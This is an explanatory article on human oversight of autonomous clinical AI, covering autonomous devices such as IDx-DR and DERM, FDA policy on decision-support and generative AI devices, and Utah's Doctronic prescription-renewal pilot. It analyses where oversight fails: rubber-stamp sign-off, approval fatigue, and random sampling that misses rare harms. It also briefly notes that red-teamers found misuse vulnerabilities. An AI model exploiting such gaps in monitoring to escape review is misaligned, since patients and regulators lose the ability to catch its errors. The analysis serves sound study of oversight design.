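# Human oversight of clinical AI that decides on its own

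## What it means for clinical AI to decide without a human

Autonomous clinical AI is software whose output takes effect on a patient's care without a clinician approving that particular output. The output may be a diagnosis, a referral, a prescription, a dose or a place in a queue. Most medical AI leaves the decision to a clinician. Most of the approved products that Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026) found in *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* gave a clinician a score, an alert or a suggested finding and left the decision to them. A smaller group of systems acts first, and people check some or all of the results later. The terms "human in the loop" and "human oversight" cover arrangements that protect patients to very different degrees.

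Utah is running a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose conversational AI asks patients about a medicine they already take and decides whether to renew the prescription. In a hypothetical case, a woman is running out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure tablet. She verifies her identity online, photographs the bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. She mentions a potassium supplement, which together with lisinopril can raise the potassium in her blood to a dangerous level. The software does not take the supplement into account and wrongly finds the renewal appropriate.

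Whether and when a physician reviews the decision depends on when she asked for the renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides the pilot into phases. If she is among the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews the decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and a careful one will notice the supplement. If she is among the next 1,000, the physician reviews it after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, perhaps when she has been taking the tablets for some days. After that, physicians review only 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, so there is at least a 90 per cent chance that no physician reviews hers unless she, the pharmacist or the software asks for a review.

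Review before issue puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before each decision takes effect. The two later arrangements put a human on the loop, meaning that a person monitors the running system and can intervene, but individual decisions take effect without them. The system therefore becomes autonomous when review moves to after a decision takes effect, even though a physician still reads every case. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, still calls the sampling phase "semi-autonomous", although decisions in that phase take effect without prior approval and the later review covers only the sampled patients.

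Human oversight is broader than either arrangement. It includes all the ways people monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system, including work done before or after a decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity and judges it by whether harms become less likely and less severe. The paper describes three layers. In real-time oversight, someone stops or changes a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people track performance across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual duties. Utah's physicians provide real-time oversight when they review prescriptions before they are issued. The monthly reports that Doctronic must send the state, which include how often physicians agreed with the software, support systemic and compliance oversight.

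### A necessary link or an outside correction

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace the "loop" to engineering diagrams of remotely supervised machines, where signals travel from sensors to an operator and instructions travel back. They argue that decision systems have no such return path, and that "in the loop" also has the everyday meaning of being kept informed. A hospital could therefore claim to have a human in the loop when it only copies a doctor into the results. Wilson and colleagues would use the metaphor much less. They would instead ask, among other questions, whether the machine waits for an instruction or acts unless someone stops it.

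Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but redefine them using much the same question. A person is in the loop, or constitutive, if the decision process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop, or corrective, if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

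They compare this with the scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. On the scale, this is one more step towards machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that it gives the human a different kind of role. If a doctor is called away from her desk before she responds, the patient gets the drug at level six but has to wait for it at level five.

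Corrective control also varies in timing. Baum and Laux call it synchronous when a person can intervene before the output takes effect, asynchronous when they review it afterwards, and anticipatory when they set limits on the system's actions in advance and can later revise them. They say asynchronous review can only shape future decisions, which is a little too strict for medicine. A renewal can cover 90 days, and a physician who spots the potassium supplement on day three can still telephone the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public account of the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, provides for Doctronic's doctors to follow up with patients as needed. How much a late review helps that patient depends on how fast the harm comes and whether anyone can undo it.

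The classification also depends on where the decision is taken to begin and end, as Baum and Laux accept. Once prescriptions are reviewed only after they are issued, no human is needed to authorise the renewal. A pharmacist must still dispense the woman's tablets, and sees that the prescription came from an AI system and may refer it to a physician. But counting the pharmacist as the human in the loop for the prescribing decision would assume a clinical assessment that the pharmacist may never have made.

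Requiring a doctor's approval also doesn't show who did the thinking, since a doctor can approve a decision the AI worked out. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said of the first phase that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". The name on the prescription is even weaker evidence, because a Doctronic physician will remain the listed prescriber in the later phases, when the AI decides independently (Drug Topics, 2026).

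### Accuracy, learning and opacity

Whether a clinical AI is autonomous depends on who has to approve its outputs, not on whether they are right. If Doctronic's physicians reviewed prescriptions after they reached the pharmacy instead of before, the software would give the same answers, but the number of wrong answers that reach patients would change. An autonomous system may make more or fewer mistakes than doctors, and the only way to know is to measure.

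Autonomy is also separate from continued learning. The narrow intensive care tools that Freyer and colleagues describe are mostly fixed after approval, yet some narrow tools are autonomous or partly so. Even a very simple rule can be autonomous. For example, a clinic's computer might cancel any repeat prescription if the patient's last blood test is more than a year old. The rule learns nothing, but a patient can lose her tablets without any clinician looking at her case. Conversely, a model that retrains itself every night may only make suggestions.

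Opacity is a third property. A system is opaque when the people who use it, or the people it affects, cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because the process is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. The clinic's one-sentence rule would be opaque to patients if the clinic never told them about it. Systems that are not autonomous are often opaque too. Freyer and colleagues list the limited explainability of outputs among the unsolved problems of narrow devices, most of which leave the final decision to a clinician. A system can also be opaque to some people and not others. Doctronic undertakes to log every decision point for review, which helps reviewers who have access to the log but not patients who don't.

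### Hard cases

An automated external defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and determines whether a shock could help. On semi-automatic models, a bystander must then press a button to deliver the shock, so there is a human in the loop. But the bystander does not judge the rhythm, and no clinician approves the decision, so the device is also autonomous in the clinical sense. Claims about safeguards often confuse human involvement with clinician involvement.

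An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous rhythm and delivers a shock without a button press, before anyone could intervene. Baum and Laux discuss a close parallel, a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct in real time, although a person may adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The cardiologist who programs the implant and revises its settings at follow-up has the same kind of anticipatory control. Neither sort of defibrillator has to contain anything an engineer would call AI, but both count as autonomous.

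Automated insulin delivery, which Gaube and colleagues examine in detail, gives the user different roles in background and mealtime dosing. A sensor tracks the glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes, a control algorithm predicts where it is heading, and a pump adjusts the background insulin by itself, often while the user sleeps. The user is on the loop for this autonomous dosing, able to override a dose or switch the automation off. At meals the user is in the loop and has to estimate the carbohydrate and start the dose. Clinicians configure the system and, in a routine case, review its records every quarter, but they do not approve individual doses. The main overseer is the patient, or a parent or school nurse. Gaube and colleagues identify alarm fatigue and automation bias as the weak points of this oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other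 evidence shows that it is wrong.

Software that reorders a radiologist's queue can harm patients even though the radiologist still reads every scan. If it moves suspected brain haemorrhages to the top and misses one, the radiologist will diagnose it later, and the delay may injure the patient. Freyer and colleagues describe an intensive care tool that ranks all the patients on a unit by their risk of deterioration over the next six hours and recommends no treatment. They class such tools as human-in-the-loop. That label fits the treatment decisions better than the ranking, which is at most human-on-the-loop because it takes effect as soon as staff start to work down the list.

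If software labels a chest X-ray normal and files the report without anyone opening the image, that output is autonomous, even if doctors were free to look. Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation has to assign people to oversight and train them for it. A doctor who could have opened the file, among thousands of others, had no such assignment. Errors in unread normal results are also harder to catch. A false alarm brings the patient to a clinician, who can discover the mistake, whereas a missed tumour gives nobody a reason to look until symptoms appear. Oversight of normal results therefore has to search for errors, for instance by having radiologists read a random sample of the scans that the software cleared.

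The clinician who signs everything unread is the hardest of these cases to classify, and is best described as a human in the loop without human oversight. For Baum and Laux, the clinician is in the loop because a mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine. They add that rubber-stamping outputs does not make someone an overseer. An attentive supervisor who never intervenes still makes a difference, they note, because that supervisor would have stopped a defective output, whereas the clinician who signs unread lets it through. For the patient, this is hardly distinguishable from autonomy.

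Such signing may result from "approval fatigue" rather than laziness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper is about AI agents in general, so how often this happens in clinics is a separate empirical question. There is also a legal question of whether a decision still counts as "solely automated" when a person signs without checking it, since data protection law has special rules for such decisions.

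### Autonomy by task and by output

These cases show that a product can be autonomous for some decisions and not others, so it is misleading to label the whole product autonomous or not. The insulin pump is autonomous for one kind of dose. Some retinal screening devices clear patients with normal results without a doctor, but refer every abnormal result to an eye specialist. A clinician then sees all the positive results, including false positives, but none of the negative ones, so the errors that no clinician sees are all cases of missed disease.

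Doctronic's software has limits of both kinds. It may not start a medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Within renewals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, it must pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or contains conflicting information, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time. But it is mostly the software that decides which cases need a physician, and when it treats a case as routine, that decision takes effect without human review. In the lisinopril example, software that gave the potassium supplement no weight would probably have found no reason to escalate the case, so the same error that made the renewal wrong would also have kept it from a physician who might have caught it.

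Assessment should therefore focus on whether each output that takes effect without human approval is safe, fair and lawful. Its safety should be compared with what happens when real clinicians, who make mistakes and get tired, review such outputs first. Its fairness depends on whether patients have a chance to learn of the decision and challenge it, and on which patients its errors affect. Its lawfulness depends on the rules on personal data, medical devices and AI, and on human rights and due process law.

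## Medical devices that already decide alone

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a device that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a clinician reading them. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker has since renamed it LumineticsCore and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The FDA authorised it for one narrow task, after a trial that compared its answers with a more thorough examination than most patients get.

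### Photographs that no specialist reads

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). IDx-DR moves the test into the primary care clinic, where these patients already go.

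A clinic staff member with four hours' training takes four photographs, two of each eye. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the images are good enough. If they are not, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator gives the patient drops that widen the pupils and then has up to three more tries. A second algorithm searches the images for signs such as bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and combines its findings into a single result: "more than mild" disease detected, or not detected. The disease includes macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

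The clinic refers a patient with a positive result to an eye specialist, who examines her before any treatment. A patient with a negative result comes back in a year, as the American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends for people with mild retinopathy or none. If the software cannot grade the photographs, the patient still needs an eye examination. The authorisation covers only adults aged 22 and over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

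The trial behind it enrolled 900 such people at ten American primary care practices in 2017. Clinic staff ran the device. Certified photographers then took a second set of pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina, along with a scan that measures swelling. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's result. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it and to the results until the data were final.

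Of the 819 people with a usable result from both sides, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software found 173 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues put its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it catches, at 87.2 per cent. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears, was 90.7 per cent after a correction for the extra high-risk patients they had recruited. They say the sensitivity exceeded a goal of 85 per cent. But its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2, and the formal test was against a floor of 75 per cent, so the trial does not show that the true figure is above 85.

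Examination by ophthalmologists was not obviously better than the software, which missed one case in eight. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who looked directly into the eye caught 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases by the same grading scale. This comparison is indirect, since no ophthalmologist examined the trial's own patients in that way. The severity of the missed cases also matters. The software flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy, but it missed 4 of the 51 patients whose disease the readers judged to be sight-threatening after taking the swelling scan into account.

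The software could not grade 33 (about 4 per cent) of the 852 people whom the readers could grade, even after drops and repeated attempts. Ten of those 33 had the disease. A clinic that treated "no result" as "nothing found" would therefore send these people home, though almost a third of them needed a specialist.

The software was also designed to detect only diabetic eye disease, so it did not report signs of other conditions. Six people with a negative result had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and 13 had changes of a kind seen in macular degeneration. Their results were correct for diabetic eye disease, but a patient who hears that her eye test was negative may well conclude that her eyes are healthy.

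### Results outside the trial

The share of patients who get an answer can be much lower in practice. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the device on 875 inpatients at a specialist diabetes hospital in Germany. Examiners could not obtain images from 10.5 per cent of the patients, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1 per cent, leaving 63.4 per cent with a grade. Patients with a grade were 46 years old on average, while those with rejected images averaged 61.

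Much of the gap from the American trial comes from differences in procedure. The German team used no drops, because drops carry a small risk for some patients and no ophthalmologist would be present in a true screening clinic. The team also allowed no retakes once the images had gone to the software. Only 32 per cent of patients with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres got a grade. Practice also mattered. One student's rejection rate fell from 46.9 per cent on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8 per cent after a break of more than six months. The FDA's evidence is thus for the device used with training, retakes and drops, and it doesn't directly cover a clinic that omits any of these.

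Where the software did return a grade, it matched the ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2 per cent of patients, rated the disease as more severe in 41.0 per cent and rated it as milder in 4.8 per cent. The European version gives four grades, so an exact match is harder to reach than in the American trial. Hunfeld and colleagues consider that overestimation does not endanger the patient. That is fair with regard to eyesight, but each unnecessary referral takes up an appointment with the specialists whose workload the device is supposed to reduce.

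Measured accuracy also depends on the grading standard. In a test on Dutch patients, an earlier version's sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 91 per cent under one grading scheme and 68 per cent under another, according to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*. The two schemes use different thresholds to separate mild from referable disease, and a regulator has to choose one when authorising a device.

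A positive screening result protects a patient only if she then sees a specialist. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* describes an American programme in which IDx-DR assisted human graders. In the AI group, 35.5 per cent of patients had a follow-up appointment within three months of screening, compared with 12 per cent in a comparison group. Almost two-thirds of the AI group still had no appointment in that time.

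### Normal X-rays and benign moles

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on a chest X-ray when it finds nothing abnormal, and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. In 2022 it received a CE mark, the certificate a device needs for sale in the European Union. Louis Plesner and other Danish radiologists tested it retrospectively on about 1,500 X-rays and reported in 2023 that it missed roughly 1 per cent of the abnormal ones. Because it was so cautious, it cleared only 28 per cent of the normal ones, or about 8 per cent of all the X-rays, and radiologists would still have read the rest. If the software wrongly clears an X-ray, the main fallback is the doctor who ordered it, who knows the patient's symptoms and can ask a radiologist to look again.

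DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses close-up photographs of skin lesions that a family doctor suspects are cancer. Patients whose lesions it classifies as suspicious are referred to a dermatologist, and those whose lesions it classifies as benign can go home without seeing one. In 2025 the company obtained a European certificate for DERM's autonomous use. That year the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, supported using DERM for three years on condition that more evidence is gathered, because there was little evidence on how well it works on black and brown skin.

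Evidence for discharging patients is harder to collect for skin lesions than for the retina, because a biopsy settles whether a lesion is cancer, but doctors seldom biopsy one that everyone believes is harmless. If the software clears a melanoma by mistake, the patient has to notice a change and return.

European certification has placed these systems in different risk classes. Hunfeld and colleagues report that IDx-DR is in class IIa, the second lowest of four. ChestLink was certified in class IIb and DERM in class III, the highest. All three can clear a patient without a specialist, so autonomy alone does not determine the class.

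### Software that escapes device regulation

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that meets four conditions, which the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information, for example symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must support or advise a health professional. And it must let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

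An autonomous system cannot meet the last condition, because no professional reviews the recommendation before it takes effect. LumineticsCore would also fail the first condition, so it would remain a device even if an ophthalmologist checked every photograph. To help software meet the review condition, the FDA recommends that developers use the software or its labelling to state the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and to explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Developers of an opaque system can provide most of this information, but a busy doctor might still be unable to judge a particular recommendation.

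The FDA's January 2026 guidance left the four conditions unchanged, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out. The main change concerns software that offers a single recommendation instead of a set of options. A single specific recommendation still fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, which compares the new text with the 2022 version, describes this as a relaxation of the third condition.

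For example, software may now use a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics to recommend one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, without FDA oversight. The FDA will still oversee the software if it also analyses laboratory spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can also go without oversight, but not if it predicts one in the next 24 hours. The policy puts more weight on the doctor's review, because a doctor who sees only one option can simply accept it instead of having to choose among several.

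### Carrying out a dosing plan

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin at home. The FDA cleared it in December 2025, and the company announced the clearance in June 2026 as the first for medical software in which patients deal directly with a large language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. The FDA did not clear a chatbot to decide how much insulin people take, although that description could suggest it did.

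According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for changing the dose. Suppose a doctor starts a patient on 10 units a night and tells the software to add 2 units every three days while her morning glucose stays above target, up to a limit of 40. The patient reports her readings by voice, and the software tells her to take 12 units. Her doctor never approved that dose, so the output is autonomous by the definition used here. But the doctor chose the rule that produced it, which is the kind of advance control that Baum and Laux call anticipatory. Software that chose the dose in the fuller sense would have to decide which insulin suits her and how fast to raise the dose.

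The FDA cleared UpDoc without a clinical study. The company showed that the device was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an existing insulin system with the same intended use, and submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use UpDoc safely. Clearance without a clinical study is easier to defend for arithmetic than for diagnosis, because applying a given rule to a given set of readings produces one right answer. The clearance also lets the company make certain later changes without a new application, as long as the same inputs always produce the same dose.

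The conversation is harder to check than the arithmetic. If the software records a spoken reading of 118 as 180, it may apply the doctor's rule correctly and still raise a dose that it should have left alone. The FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. A spokesperson for the US health department has since told MedTech Dive that the FDA has not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI, which seems to conflict with the company's claim. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, suggests that the language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol works out the dose, which could explain both statements.

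In 2018, the FDA authorised AI to make a diagnostic decision independently. McGuireWoods, writing later, expects clinical AI to keep supporting clinicians and not to win approval for independent decisions about diagnosis or treatment. UpDoc is consistent with the forecast about treatment.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The tasks that regulators have let software perform alone are narrow, and people can check the answers. A reading centre can determine whether a retina shows disease, and someone can check a dose with a calculator. The software can also refer cases it should not decide, usually to a specialist. Generative AI makes it harder to keep the task narrow and check the answers, because people can ask it anything and it may answer the same question differently each time.

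In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It suggests judging each device function by the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output and by how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four levels of independence: information that does not direct anyone, information that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action.

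Autonomous actions vary in risk and are not always the most dangerous outputs. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even under similar supervision, because a mistake in the stroke treatment can kill. Information alone can also be high-risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA's examples of high-risk information include advice on adjusting long-acting insulin and on whether to go to hospital with chest pain. Adding "talk to your doctor" to such advice does not make it less directive.

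"Supervised" is the loosest term on the grid, since it could mean that a doctor is in the loop or only on the loop. The FDA is considering tests that are more exact than a general requirement for supervision. They would check whether software agents that carry out several steps by themselves stop for a human before taking an irreversible action.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for professionals, because patients may be less able to tell when an answer is wrong. The FDA raises the same issue about functions for generalists and those for specialists. When a clinician and an AI system work together, it may be necessary to test the pair rather than the software alone, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

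The FDA compares its proposed testing to the way doctors qualify. A device would first go through standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, and would then have to perform well in conditions close to real care, such as running alongside clinicians who can't see its answers. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including independent clinicians reviewing a sample of real cases. Innolitics, which advises device makers and has lobbied for this exchange since 2024, argues that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. That may be true, but patients would already have been exposed to those failures by the time they were caught.

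The FDA's paper is not policy or guidance, even in draft form, and the agency has left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the grid does not define which software counts as a device or how much evidence each position on the grid would require. The FDA is taking comments until October 19, 2026. Its first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

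## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Since December 2025, before the FDA had settled how it will regulate generative AI, patients in Utah have been able to ask Doctronic's software to renew a prescription. The state allows this under a programme that relaxes the rules on who may practise medicine. The programme is a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator suspends named rules for a limited, monitored trial.

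The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the sandbox. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office cannot suspend a rule unless the agency that regulates the field also signs. For health care, that is usually the state's Division of Professional Licensing. Each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for up to twelve months, and the Office can end it at any time. Software from Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI is allowed to renew existing prescriptions. Nolla Health's software can diagnose and treat acne, and Expect Fitness's can screen symptoms and guide patients through physical therapy exercises.

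In its agreement with Doctronic, signed in October 2025, the Division promises not to act against the company for unlawful conduct, including practising without a licence, when the software authorises a renewal. It gives similar protection to a physician whose only role in the renewal is as the named prescriber. Federal law still applies in full, and patients keep their right to sue.

### When physicians stop checking every renewal

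Before the software assesses a patient, it looks up her prescription in Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it must pass the case to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also limits how many times a patient can renew each medicine before she has to see a clinician, in person or remotely.

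Accounts of the pilot differ on how long physicians must review renewals in advance. The signed agreement requires advance review for the first 250 patients in the whole pilot. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the requirement was 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The state has since adopted a rule similar to the one Becker's described. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each medication group now leaves phase one separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the Office's approval.

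The change makes phase one much longer. Doctronic's formulary, the list of medicines it may renew, has nine classes, including cardiovascular drugs and drugs that prevent blood clots. If those classes are the groups, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last class leaves phase one. Safe renewals of blood pressure tablets will no longer count towards releasing blood thinners from advance review.

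Under the agreement, physicians still review the renewals of all 1,000 patients in phase two, and sampling begins only in phase three. The Utah Department of Commerce described phase two similarly in April 2026. Fierce Healthcare, however, reports that the company will sample 10 per cent of cases in phase two.

Reports also give the number of medicines as 190, 191 or 192. The signed formulary has 192 numbered entries. The state has since cut the list to 190 by removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate in one of the listed headache remedies. The remaining medicines range from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban, so the total is a poor measure of the risk.

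About seven months after the pilot began, Fierce Healthcare reported that physicians were still approving every renewal, and the Office's FAQ still says that moving to phase two requires the Office's approval. As far as the public record shows, the best-known example of autonomous prescribing has not yet run without a physician approving each renewal. The initial term ends in October 2026, but Doctronic can ask the Office to extend it.

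Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure before it advances, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum agreement rate. For Legion's pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98 per cent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000. Without such a threshold, neither Doctronic nor its critics can tell in advance what result would keep physicians in the loop.

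### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with about 91% of them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the remaining 9% or so, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

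A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases and sided with the software in about 43 of them, which raised the agreement rate from 91 per cent to 97 per cent. That would have left about 22 recommendations that neither physician was ready to approve on the information available.

The 91 per cent figure is the better estimate of how often a single physician, working as most physicians do, would accept the software's recommendation. The second review, which produced the 97 per cent figure, could only raise the agreement rate, because no second physician reviewed the 655 renewals that the first had approved. Some of those might have drawn an objection too. The 97 per cent figure has still drawn the most favourable attention. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, cites it without the 91 per cent and calls the results very reasonable.

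Both figures also depend on what the software asked patients, because physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information it had gathered. In the lisinopril example, a careful physician could catch the error because the patient had mentioned her potassium supplement. If the software had never asked about supplements, the physician could have agreed with a dangerous renewal, and it would have counted as a success.

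The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company has an interest in a high agreement rate. Their judgements may still be correct, but people outside the company need to check the results. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which it lists among its improvements to the pilot in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board. The published agreement rates do not come from that evaluation.

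Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, for example, the software would have recommended 180 renewals, and the unresolved 3 per cent would be about five of them. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 6 per cent.

An unresolved case may be harmless, as when a physician asks for a blood test that turns out normal. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases on a published scale and put none above "minor-to-moderate". About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no report of a serious safety incident from the company or the public. That is reassuring about phase one, but because physicians could stop a bad renewal in that phase, it cannot show what would have happened without them. Third-party red-teamers, who deliberately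 try to make a system fail, found potential vulnerabilities to misuse, though the Office thinks the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely.

According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. If so, some of the disagreement with the software reflects ordinary differences between doctors. But the agreement rate does not distinguish a difference in preference, such as whether to order a blood test, from a serious mistake, and it can count two doctors as agreeing when both have overlooked the same drug interaction.

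Physicians considered 31 per cent of the escalations overly cautious, or about 87 of the 280 in the example. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. Patients would benefit if the system could identify those 87 cases. If it becomes less cautious across the board, it will also approve some of the 193 that physicians thought it was right to escalate. The Office welcomes the current caution and sees no urgent need to reduce it.

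Doctronic's earlier evidence came from its own team's study of 500 urgent care visits. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent. The pilot's 91 per cent figure, despite its weaknesses, is more relevant to renewals, because urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on how a long-standing condition has changed.

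### What 250 safe renewals can prove

Physicians could review 250 renewals and find no serious error even if the true error rate were above zero. If each renewal has a probability p of containing a serious error, the chance of seeing none in 250 is (1 − p)^250, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1.2 per cent. The rule of three approximates this upper 95 per cent bound on the error rate as 3/n after n cases with no event, here 3/250.

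A rate of 1.2 per cent would mean 120 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 reviews are too few to establish that. If the next 1,000 were also free of serious error, the bound would fall to 3/1,250, or 0.24 per cent, which is 24 in 10,000. Most of the statistical evidence therefore comes from phase two, in which physicians review prescriptions after they have gone out.

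The same arithmetic supports the switch to counting by medication group. If the original 250 cases had been spread evenly over nine classes, each would have had about 28. Finding no serious errors in 28 cases is compatible with a serious error rate as high as about 10 per cent, which would be alarming for a blood thinner. If there are none in 250 cases in each group, the upper limit falls to 1.2 per cent. Even then, a rarely prescribed medicine might appear only once or twice among its group's 250 cases.

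Sampling in phase three has a different weakness, because it can miss every harmful prescription when there are only a few. If five harmful prescriptions go out and physicians review a random 10 per cent of all renewals, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5). At the 5 per cent rate that the agreement also allows, the chance is 23 per cent. It reaches 95 per cent only when there are 29 harmful prescriptions at the higher sampling rate, or 59 at the lower.

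These figures hold only if physicians recognise every harmful prescription in the sample. If they recognise only half, a 10 per cent sample does no better than a 5 per cent sample with perfect reviewers. Random sampling can estimate the rate of common errors well, but it is poor at detecting rare, serious harm.

Doctronic has other safeguards. Pharmacists and patients can ask for a physician, the company must report any harm it learns of, and a second AI model is supposed to check every conversation. That model covers far more cases than the physicians will, but it might miss the same problems as the first, and the agreement sets no accuracy requirement for it. The state could also make better use of the same number of physician reviews by having physicians check every blood thinner renewal and only a small sample of vitamin renewals.

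### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) found out about the pilot after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every renewal calls for a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without one, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

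The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, that physicians were reviewing every renewal, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if the software proved unsafe. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory. The physician review addressed the board's immediate concern, but it applied only to phase one. The board argued that every renewal needs a clinician, while the pilot is meant to test whether most renewals can be handled without one.

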